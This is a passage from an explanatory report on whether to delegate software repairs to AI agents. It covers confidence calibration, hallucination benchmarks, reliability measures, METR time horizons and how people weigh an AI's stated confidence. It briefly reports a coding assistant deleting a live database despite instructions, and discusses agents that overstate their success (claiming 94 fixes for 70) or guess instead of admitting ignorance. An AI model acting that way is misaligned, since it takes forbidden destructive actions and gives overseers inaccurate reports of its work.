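| It knows the answer | 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| It is firmly mistaken | 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| It has no idea | 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence estimate that follows consistency is low for the third question but similarly high for the first two. Yax and colleagues saw this in Qwen3.5-9B on medical topics it hadn't trained on. Its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its actual accuracy was often close to zero.

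On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the same model's confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). But the confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency on science or medicine questions. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

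A model has no direct access to the truth, so it can't tell a firm false belief from a firm true one by how firm it is. The agent that wrongly believes a login should last a day, for instance, would probably write the same faulty patch ten times out of ten. Its consistency wouldn't reveal the mistake, so it would need results from similar repairs to learn that it tends to get this wrong.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency as a first-person signal, which the model gets from its own state, and accuracy on familiar topics as third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could also learn from the model's results. On that reading, these models have some knowledge from the inside of how settled their answers are. This knowledge is still informative when a model is good at a subject, because most of its settled answers are right, and least informative where the model has learned something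 false.

These were small models answering without written reasoning, so large agents may behave differently. But *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found something similar in models that interpret images. Researchers trained three of them to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The models learned how good they were overall. But training on their own results taught them no more about which kinds were hard for them than training on another model's results, even though the researchers chose a second model with different strengths. Mostly, the same kinds were hard for all the models, and other models' average accuracy correctly predicted which of two kinds was harder 94% to 98% of the time. This suggests that other agents' results on similar repairs could be about as useful to the engineer as her own agent's opinion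 of which repairs are hard.

### How much models differ in admitting ignorance

Developers' choices seem to strongly affect one part of self-assessment, whether a model admits that it doesn't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its sibling, Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort it was 59%, according to the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

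Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. If the first answers 4% of the other 400 wrongly, it gives 16 wrong answers, and 97% of its full answers are right. If the second answers 59% of them wrongly, it gives 236 wrong answers, and only 72% of its full answers are right. A user would have good reason to trust the first model more, although both know the same amount.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily have a lower rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, because it guessed much less. A low rate isn't enough on its own, since a model that refused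 every question would have a rate of 0%.

The developers whose models have the most knowledge and guess the least have also changed within a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led because it rarely guessed, while models from OpenAI and xAI did well because of their greater knowledge. By autumn 2026, an Anthropic model had the most knowledge and Google's models guessed the least. This makes it unlikely that models have to guess more as they become more capable, though the scores don't measure which training decisions made the difference. Understanding the problem has not been enough to solve it, since Astra's developer, OpenAI, employed three of the four researchers who explained in 2025 why grading rewards guesses.

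All of this evidence is about recalling facts rather than completing tasks. A model can recognise that it doesn't know when a library was released and decline to answer, but an agent repairing code rarely meets such a clear gap in its knowledge, and it can look up the release date anyway. It is more likely to fail because it has misunderstood the code without noticing. An agent with a rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience could therefore still accept most of the repairs it will fail. Testing this would require a repair benchmark that lets agents decline tasks and penalises failed patches, the change Kalai and colleagues propose for SWE-bench.

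## Whether average success is enough to justify delegation

Suppose the engineer finds an agent that estimates it succeeds at 98% of repairs, and its record confirms this. She could still lose by delegating to it, because the success rate doesn't measure how much damage the failed repairs do.

### Two agents that succeed equally often

Agent X and Agent Y both succeed at 98% of tasks. Each of X's failures costs 10. Y's failures cost only 5, except that one in a hundred wipes out customer data and costs 5,000. The expected loss per task is

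Agent X: 0.02 × 10 = 0.20

Agent Y: 0.02 × (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 5,000) = 1.10.

If each delegated task saves the engineer work worth 1, she gains 0.80 per task with X and loses 0.10 per task with Y.

A trial probably won't reveal this. Suppose she gives each agent 500 tasks. Both fail about ten times, but Y causes a large failure only once in 5,000 tasks on average, so there is a 90% chance (0.9998^500) that it causes none during the trial. In that case, Y's losses will total about 50, compared with about 100 for X, and Y will probably look like the safer agent. She would need thousands of tasks to have a good chance of seeing a large failure.

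The usual scores for self-assessment don't help either. If both agents give 98% before every task, they can expect the same calibration error, AUROC and Brier score, because these measures treat all failures alike. The break-even formula accounts for the size of the loss, but she has to enter the average loss per failure. For Y that is about 55, but she will probably estimate it at 5 from her trial.

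Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They contrast how AI developers test agents with aviation, where the US regulator's target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target limits catastrophic errors directly, and an average success rate cannot show that an agent meets a similar target.

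### Long jobs and repeated attempts

A high success rate on each step also becomes a much lower one over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps without an error. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to get 99.9% of its steps right.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the job, but agents often notice and fix their mistakes. Repairing half of its errors would raise this agent's chance of finishing to 61%, and repairing nine in ten would raise it to 90%. The remaining errors are the ones it can't recognise, and these matter more as jobs get longer.

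If an AI system succeeds at 98% of software repairs, the chance that 34 repairs all work is only about 50%. One failure may be a small nuisance if each repair is useful without the others. But if a software release needs all 34, it has an even chance of being broken.

Researchers have two measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

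pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 66%. Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the attempt that worked, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. If every attempt has consequences, as when an agent handles the same refund request from many customers, the right measure is pass^k.

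An agent's chance of success on a particular task often differs from its average, so repeated attempts at that task often have the same result. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table compares this pattern with an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task, assuming that the GPT-5 agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third.

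| | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always succeeds on a third, never on a third, half the time on the rest | 50% | 65% | 35% |

Suppose an engineer can delegate to two agents that both truthfully report a 50% success rate. One has the same chance of success on every task, while the other never completes a third of its tasks. Retrying is much less useful with the second agent, because many of its failures are on tasks it never completes. But if the engineer learns to recognise those tasks and does them herself, the second agent's success rate on the rest is 75%. She can't improve the first agent's rate by choosing which tasks to delegate.

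### Easy tasks that models sometimes get wrong

Models can be inconsistent even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people could answer without special knowledge. One prompt shows some coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four related versions, so the results show whether a model that solves one version also solves the others.

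The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every family of related questions at least once. But on average they solved only 85.8% of families consistently across repeated runs and related versions, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

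Those numbers make models look less reliable on easy tasks than they generally are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. They also counted a task as easy if a majority of people could do it, which is a much less demanding standard than getting it right every time. People would also make mistakes if they repeated an easy task all day, such as counting steaming mugs.

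The kind of task also matters. About 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. The engineer's bugs mostly involve text, so her agent may be steadier than these results suggest, unless a repair requires it to look at a web page and judge its layout.

### Reliability and accuracy in agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in agents that use tools, as one of four dimensions of reliability they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

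| Dimension | Question | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task turn out the same way each time? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Success rate with reworded instructions, tool faults or new data formats, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Brier score, calibration and AUROC |
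| Safety | How much harm does it do when it breaks a rule? | Share of tasks with a violation, and how severe the violations are |

If a share p of a task's runs succeed, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, since both results are predictable, but only 0.04 if three of the five succeed. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% after the researchers reword the instructions gets a robustness score of 72/80, or 0.9.

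The 15 models in the study date from early 2024 to mid-2026. They attempted 165 general tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones.

Agents that could do a task often succeeded on some runs and failed on others, even though the researchers set output randomness to zero on models that allow it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, so their runs vary more. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but several did worse when the same request was worded differently. The engineer and a colleague could therefore get different results if they described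 the same bug in different words.

The researchers found clearer progress on safety. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results may not hold for other kinds of work, because the researchers used only 26 customer-service tasks and one set of agent software per benchmark.

The safety score would not distinguish Agent X from Agent Y. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. If every failure counts as a violation and only Y's large ones are serious, both agents score 0.995. A serious violation counts four times as much as a minor one on this scale, but Y's large failures cost 1,000 times as much as its small ones. Rabanser and colleagues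 keep safety out of their overall score because averages can hide rare disasters. They also report the number of violations at each severity level, which would be more useful to the engineer than the safety score.

Agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different patterns, as the two agents with a 50% success rate illustrate, so reliability needs to be measured separately. Some would object that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

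### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are often used to summarise how much work an agent could take over, and they are easy to misread as a rule for when to delegate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, the measure behind Cotra's forecasts. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, mostly by timing them. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

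The two horizons can be far apart. For GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, they were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so these two points determine all of it. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the odds of success are

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

At 25 minutes the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives β = 0.81. The engineer's break-even probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, which the curve reaches at about nine minutes. It reaches a 98% probability of success at about one minute. So a model with a horizon of more than two hours would meet her standard only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

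These last two figures are extrapolations, and they show how steeply the horizon shrinks rather than what GPT-5 could do. In a note published by METR, one of the original study's main authors explains that even the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one, because the curve has too few adjustable parameters. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each length range, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

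Since GPT-5, the 50% horizons have grown quickly, and so has the uncertainty about them.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | – |

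The figures for GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview come from *METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's summary of METR's results. Newer models have overtaken every model in the table. METR marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Cotra also points out that the human times for many of the long tasks are estimated rather than measured.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems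 and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If that holds for the engineer's bugs, she gains little by delegating the five-minute ones and keeping the 25-minute ones.

METR warns in its note that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours. Critical tasks that are hard to verify may need a success rate of 98% or more. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do much worse when METR judges their results as a whole. Horizons also differ between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

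The people whom METR times are also new to the project. A bug that takes the engineer half an hour, because she knows the code, might take a newcomer two hours. It would be a two-hour task on METR's scale, so she would overestimate the agent's chances if she compared its time horizon with her own working time.

### From benchmarks to real work

METR addressed some of these limits in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker at work that required judgment. When METR had them design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

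Data from inside AI companies suggest shorter horizons than the benchmark does. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If success falls as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon on this work is roughly two or three hours, well below METR's latest figures.

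The gap looks even wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the best models in September 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). However, METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which Naam extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. The ratios also fell to 33 and 41 when he compared each company's internal figure with its own models. Researchers may also delegate tasks that nobody could do, which would lower the internal figures. Even if these problems account for most of the gap, a principal who needs 80% success would be unwise to rely on a benchmark horizon.

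### Which tasks tolerate failure

A principal need not wait for an agent that never fails, because the alternative is usually a person, and people fail too. If the engineer wipes out customer data once in 2,000 repairs, those accidents alone cost her an average of 2.50 per repair. Agent Y's failures cost 1.10 per repair in total, so she would do less damage by delegating to it. Comparisons between people and AI often leave out human failures. METR, for example, bases its human times on successful attempts only, and ErnestScribbler found that including the failed ones would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

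A principal can also reduce the losses from failures without improving the agent. The table gives the expected loss per task for Agents X and Y under different precautions, excluding the cost of the precautions.

| Precaution | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| A review catches nine in ten failures before they do harm | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| The same review, but large failures do their damage during the work | 0.02 | 1.01 |
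| No review, but a backup limits the cost of any failure to 50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Review works well for a faulty patch because the patch does no harm until someone installs it, but review is nearly useless against an agent that deletes the database during the task. A backup protects against Agent Y's failures as well as a review that catches nearly everything, and it makes Y cheaper than X. So the engineer should find out whether Y needs access to the live database before she asks it for a better estimate of its success rate.

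Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. When someone reviews the output before it takes effect, an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying, which helps explain why coding assistants became popular despite their errors. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unfit to run unattended.

Failure matters least in tasks where it is easy to check for bad results and try again. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled only nine of 87 open conjectures, but a computer checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust the other 78 attempts. Failure also matters little in brainstorming and first drafts, because a person chooses what to keep, and in prototypes or experiments on a copy of the service, where the worst outcome is wasted time. Searching for security flaws can be worth delegating even to an agent that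 misses most of them, since each one it finds is a gain, but not if the engineer treats the search as proof that the code is safe.

Tasks such as moving money, deleting records, messaging customers and running long unattended jobs need much higher reliability, because the harm may be done before anyone can check or the failure may look like success. Checking can also take more work as agents improve. According to the METR note, an agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more human work to fix.

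A higher success rate doesn't always make a task safer to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. If good tests reject the faulty code, those failures waste little more than computing time. But if an agent wrongly judges a training run to be healthy, days of expensive computing could be wasted. A principal might therefore reasonably delegate the coding before relying on agents alone for the checks.

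## How people weigh an AI's stated confidence

An agent's estimate can help the engineer only if she interprets it well. If she knows that agents tend to overrate their chances on hard repairs, she might treat a stated 92% as closer to 60%. People who see value in biased estimates assume that users will make this kind of adjustment. Sceptics reply that people take the numbers at close to face value, and that a fluent answer can also make them overconfident.

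### What people infer from an explanation

An AI often gives only an answer and some reasons for it, so people have to guess how likely the answer is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. UC Irvine (2025) reports that the study had 301 participants and appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2025. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

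| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's hidden confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the people reading the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

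In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations raised their estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence. A long account of how a patch works may therefore make the engineer trust the patch more without helping her spot a bad one.

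When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though, because most of them didn't know the subjects. Across these experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overrode the model, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. The engineer has more to gain from an honest warning because she can fix the bug herself.

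### Doubt in words and in numbers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether expressions of doubt make people rely less on an AI. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most saw an AI's answers, only half of which were correct. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal versions, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

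| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording had a statistically significant effect compared with the AI that expressed no doubt. The researchers had assigned the doubts at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. Participants did better because they became more careful. They searched the internet after 34% of answers with a first-person doubt, compared with 23% of confident answers, and they were about as accurate on the confident answers as on the doubtful ones. But they did no better than people with no AI, nearly all of whom searched for themselves.

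*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared words with numbers in a much larger experiment. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or a medicine dose. Some answers had a high or low confidence label, some had a figure of 85% or 30%, and some used confident or doubtful wording. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is very small if the signals mean anything like 85% and 30%, and the researchers found no sign that it was larger for percentages than for the other formats. After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the format no longer affected their trust.

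People may respond weakly to stated confidence partly because they don't agree on what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. Someone who reads "92%" as "92% of this patch is correct" can't adjust the number properly, even if she knows exactly how overconfident the agent is. The engineer can avoid this problem by asking for the chance that the whole patch will work.

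### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Constantin (July 2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The two results come from different parts of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

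| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" answers | 44% | 3% | One experiment with 310 people |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Several experiments combined, without payment for accuracy |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | The unpaid groups in another experiment, where "I don't know" fell from 17% to 1% |

Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show what AI advice does in general, since a model that answered the questions correctly would have raised accuracy.

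The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative because participants could decline to answer any question. But trusting an AI is sensible if it is usually right, and participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

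Small payments only partly solved the problem. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. One of these experiments reminded people of the payments before every question. Without AI, 41% of answers in that experiment were "I don't know" and 27% were correct. With AI, the shares were 8% and 16%. If these shares cover all the questions, 32% of answers were wrong without AI and 76% with it, and people lost an average of about half a cent per question without AI and 6 cents with it. Payment did make people with access to AI ask for advice less often and answer more accurately than unpaid people with the same access.

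In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people still rarely said "I don't know" (7% of the time when paid, against 39% without AI). An engineer whose software displays a suggested fix next to every bug may therefore be less likely to stop and ask whether anyone knows the answer. These experiments suggest that people often fail to discount a plausible answer when they have no reason to doubt it. They don't show how well people discount an AI's stated confidence, because the AI didn't state any.

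### Comparing the agent with oneself

Delegating a task is different from accepting an answer, because the engineer has to choose before she sees the work. She also has to judge whether she would do it better herself. Suppose a failed repair costs 40 whoever causes it, a success is worth 10, and she would succeed with probability q. Ignoring the cost of her time, the value of keeping the task is

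V = 10q − 40(1 − q) = 50q − 40.

Putting this into the break-even formula, (V + 40)/50, gives q, her own chance of success, so she should delegate when the agent's chance is higher. The earlier value of V = 5 corresponds to q = 90%.

Her own estimate can be wrong too. Suppose the agent states a 92% chance of success but succeeds 80% of the time, while she estimates 90% for herself but succeeds 75% of the time. If she takes both estimates at face value, she delegates, which is the right choice. If she corrects only the agent's, she compares 80% with 90% and keeps the task, which lowers her payoff by an average of 2.5. Learning to discount the agent's estimates can therefore make her decisions worse if she doesn't also discount her own.

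Professionals can be far more overconfident than this. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, published in Information Systems Research, describes an experiment in which 149 German estate agents had to predict the asking prices of four flats to within 10%. They could hand any of the predictions to an AI, but couldn't see its figure before deciding. They received no feedback until the end. Those who got no explanation of how the AI worked overestimated their own success rate by an average of 43.3 percentage points.

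The others had first seen charts showing how the AI used features such as floor space. Their overconfidence was lower, at 29.3 points, although the charts didn't make them significantly better at predicting prices or change their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. When they could see a flat's details before choosing whether to delegate, they delegated 54% of predictions, compared with 41% in the other group, and the average error fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. They would still have done better by delegating every prediction, because the AI's average error was about €114,000.

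A second experiment found a similar but smaller effect among 200 finance and insurance workers, who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Explanations reduced their overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 points and raised the share of correct predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%. The researchers had also tested how difficult each loan was for people to predict without AI.

| | Accuracy of people without AI | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
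|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Without explanations, people were almost as confident about the harder loans as the easier ones, just as some agents hardly lower their estimates when tasks get harder. The explanations helped people a little, mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from theirs. The engineer might benefit in a similar way from asking an agent how it would approach a bug. If it points to a cause she hadn't considered, she has reason to doubt her own plan and possibly to trust the agent's. But the charts in these experiments showed how a prediction model really worked, whereas an agent may not do what it says it plans to do.

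People also change their opinion of an AI when they consider a specific case. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, by Spitzer and Holstein (2026), 240 participants had to either decide whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year or delegate the decision to an AI. They rated their own ability and the AI's, first in general and then for each of 12 cases, without learning any results. On average, their ratings of themselves stayed about the same, but those who got no extra information rated the AI about 10 points higher for individual cases than in general.

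Spitzer and Holstein call this gap "AI optimism", although people's ratings of the AI for individual cases averaged between 68% and 75% across the groups, below its actual accuracy of 77%. The gap became small and non-significant for people who saw only charts of the AI's accuracy on different groups of people, but it remained for those who also saw charts of incomes in the data.

More worryingly, people's impressions of individual cases influenced their choices without clearly improving the results. Participants delegated more when they felt less able than usual or thought the AI was especially well suited to a case. But rating the AI higher had no clear effect on whether the result was correct, and results were slightly worse when participants rated themselves higher than usual. An engineer's feeling that an agent can do a particular task may therefore be a poor guide to whether she should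 delegate it, even if her overall opinion of the agent is about right.

### How using AI changes people's view of themselves

Working with an AI can also distort people's estimates of their own performance. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people worked on 20 law-school admission problems with help from ChatGPT. They scored about 13, roughly three more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had scored about 17. ChatGPT alone scored higher than people did with its help. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

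A second experiment offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores correctly, but those using AI still overestimated. These people were judging work they had done with ChatGPT, so the results don't directly show that they would overrate themselves without it. But the results do suggest that someone who often works with an AI will find it hard to tell how much of the success is her own. The engineer needs to know this to estimate q, her chance of fixing the bug alone.

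An AI's stated confidence may also directly affect how people judge their own competence. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker when people learned straight away whether each decision was correct. An agent that says it is 92% confident every time could therefore raise both estimates a person compares when deciding whether to delegate, that of the agent's competence and that of their own.

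### Learning the discount from results

Overconfident AI can do harm when people haven't learned to allow for it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports one experiment in which people misused an overconfident AI more than a well-calibrated one and gained less accuracy from its help. But people who work with an agent for months might learn how much to discount its stated confidence.

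In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how 200 people weighed an AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 rounds, an AI said which colour of dot was most common on a screen and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. The screen showed equal numbers of each colour, so the only clue was the AI's confidence. After every round, participants learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed between groups.

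| AI's confidence | Correct judgments in the first 10 rounds | Correct judgments in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount the overconfident AI's stated confidence and ended up judging that AI as accurately as the standard AI. They had more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% never learned to use the AI's confidence well, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

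Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is the person's basic trust in the AI and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. By this formula, they would read a stated confidence of 50% as about 65% and one of 92% as about 91%, so at first they barely discounted high confidence.

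After each result, b and w change in proportion to the difference between what happened and what the person expected. Suppose both change at a rate of 0.1, and the AI states 92% confidence. If it fails, the person will read the next 92% as about 84%. If it succeeds, she will read the next 92% as only about half a percentage point higher than before. She therefore learns about an overconfident AI mostly from seeing it fail.

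The experiment made learning unusually easy because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC works out to above 0.99, and someone who made the best possible use of it would have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex's advance estimates for difficult repairs had an AUROC of 0.62. If those estimates followed similar bell curves and half of the repairs worked, even a perfect learner could correctly predict only about 59% of outcomes. With practice, the engineer could still learn how often the agent succeeds overall, but she could not learn to pick out the failures reliably from its estimates.

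An engineer would also get feedback much more slowly than the participants did. They finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes, but if she delegates one comparable repair a week, she would need almost a year to see 50 results. By then, the developer may well have replaced the model. She will learn from the agent's failures if she trusts it too much, but if she trusts it too little, she will keep the work and not find out whether the agent could have done it.

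Feedback can even make her discount less accurate if she doesn't notice failures. If she relied on the reports of the agent that fixed 70 of 100 bugs but claimed to have fixed 94, she would conclude that 92% was about right. She would make the same mistake if faults appeared months later and she didn't trace them to the agent's patches. She will probably learn to trust an agent like Agent Y long before it destroys any customer data.

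## What independent evidence for a delegation decision requires

If the engineer learns about an agent only from its own estimates and summaries, working with it for longer may not teach her much. She needs independent evidence, meaning evidence of the agent's competence that does not depend on the agent's own judgment. For example, she could look at the results of a test that a colleague wrote and ran, rather than rely on the agent's assurance that the test passed.

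### Five requirements

The source of the evidence must not share the agent's errors. If the agent wrongly assumes that a login should last a day, a reviewer who believes the same thing will approve its patch. The tasks tested must resemble the principal's own, with enough trials to reveal failures at the rate that matters to her. Someone other than the agent must decide which attempts worked. The evidence must also apply to the version of the agent she will use, because developers often replace their models.

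| Source | Errors not shared | Tasks like hers | Enough trials | Scored by someone else | Valid after an update |
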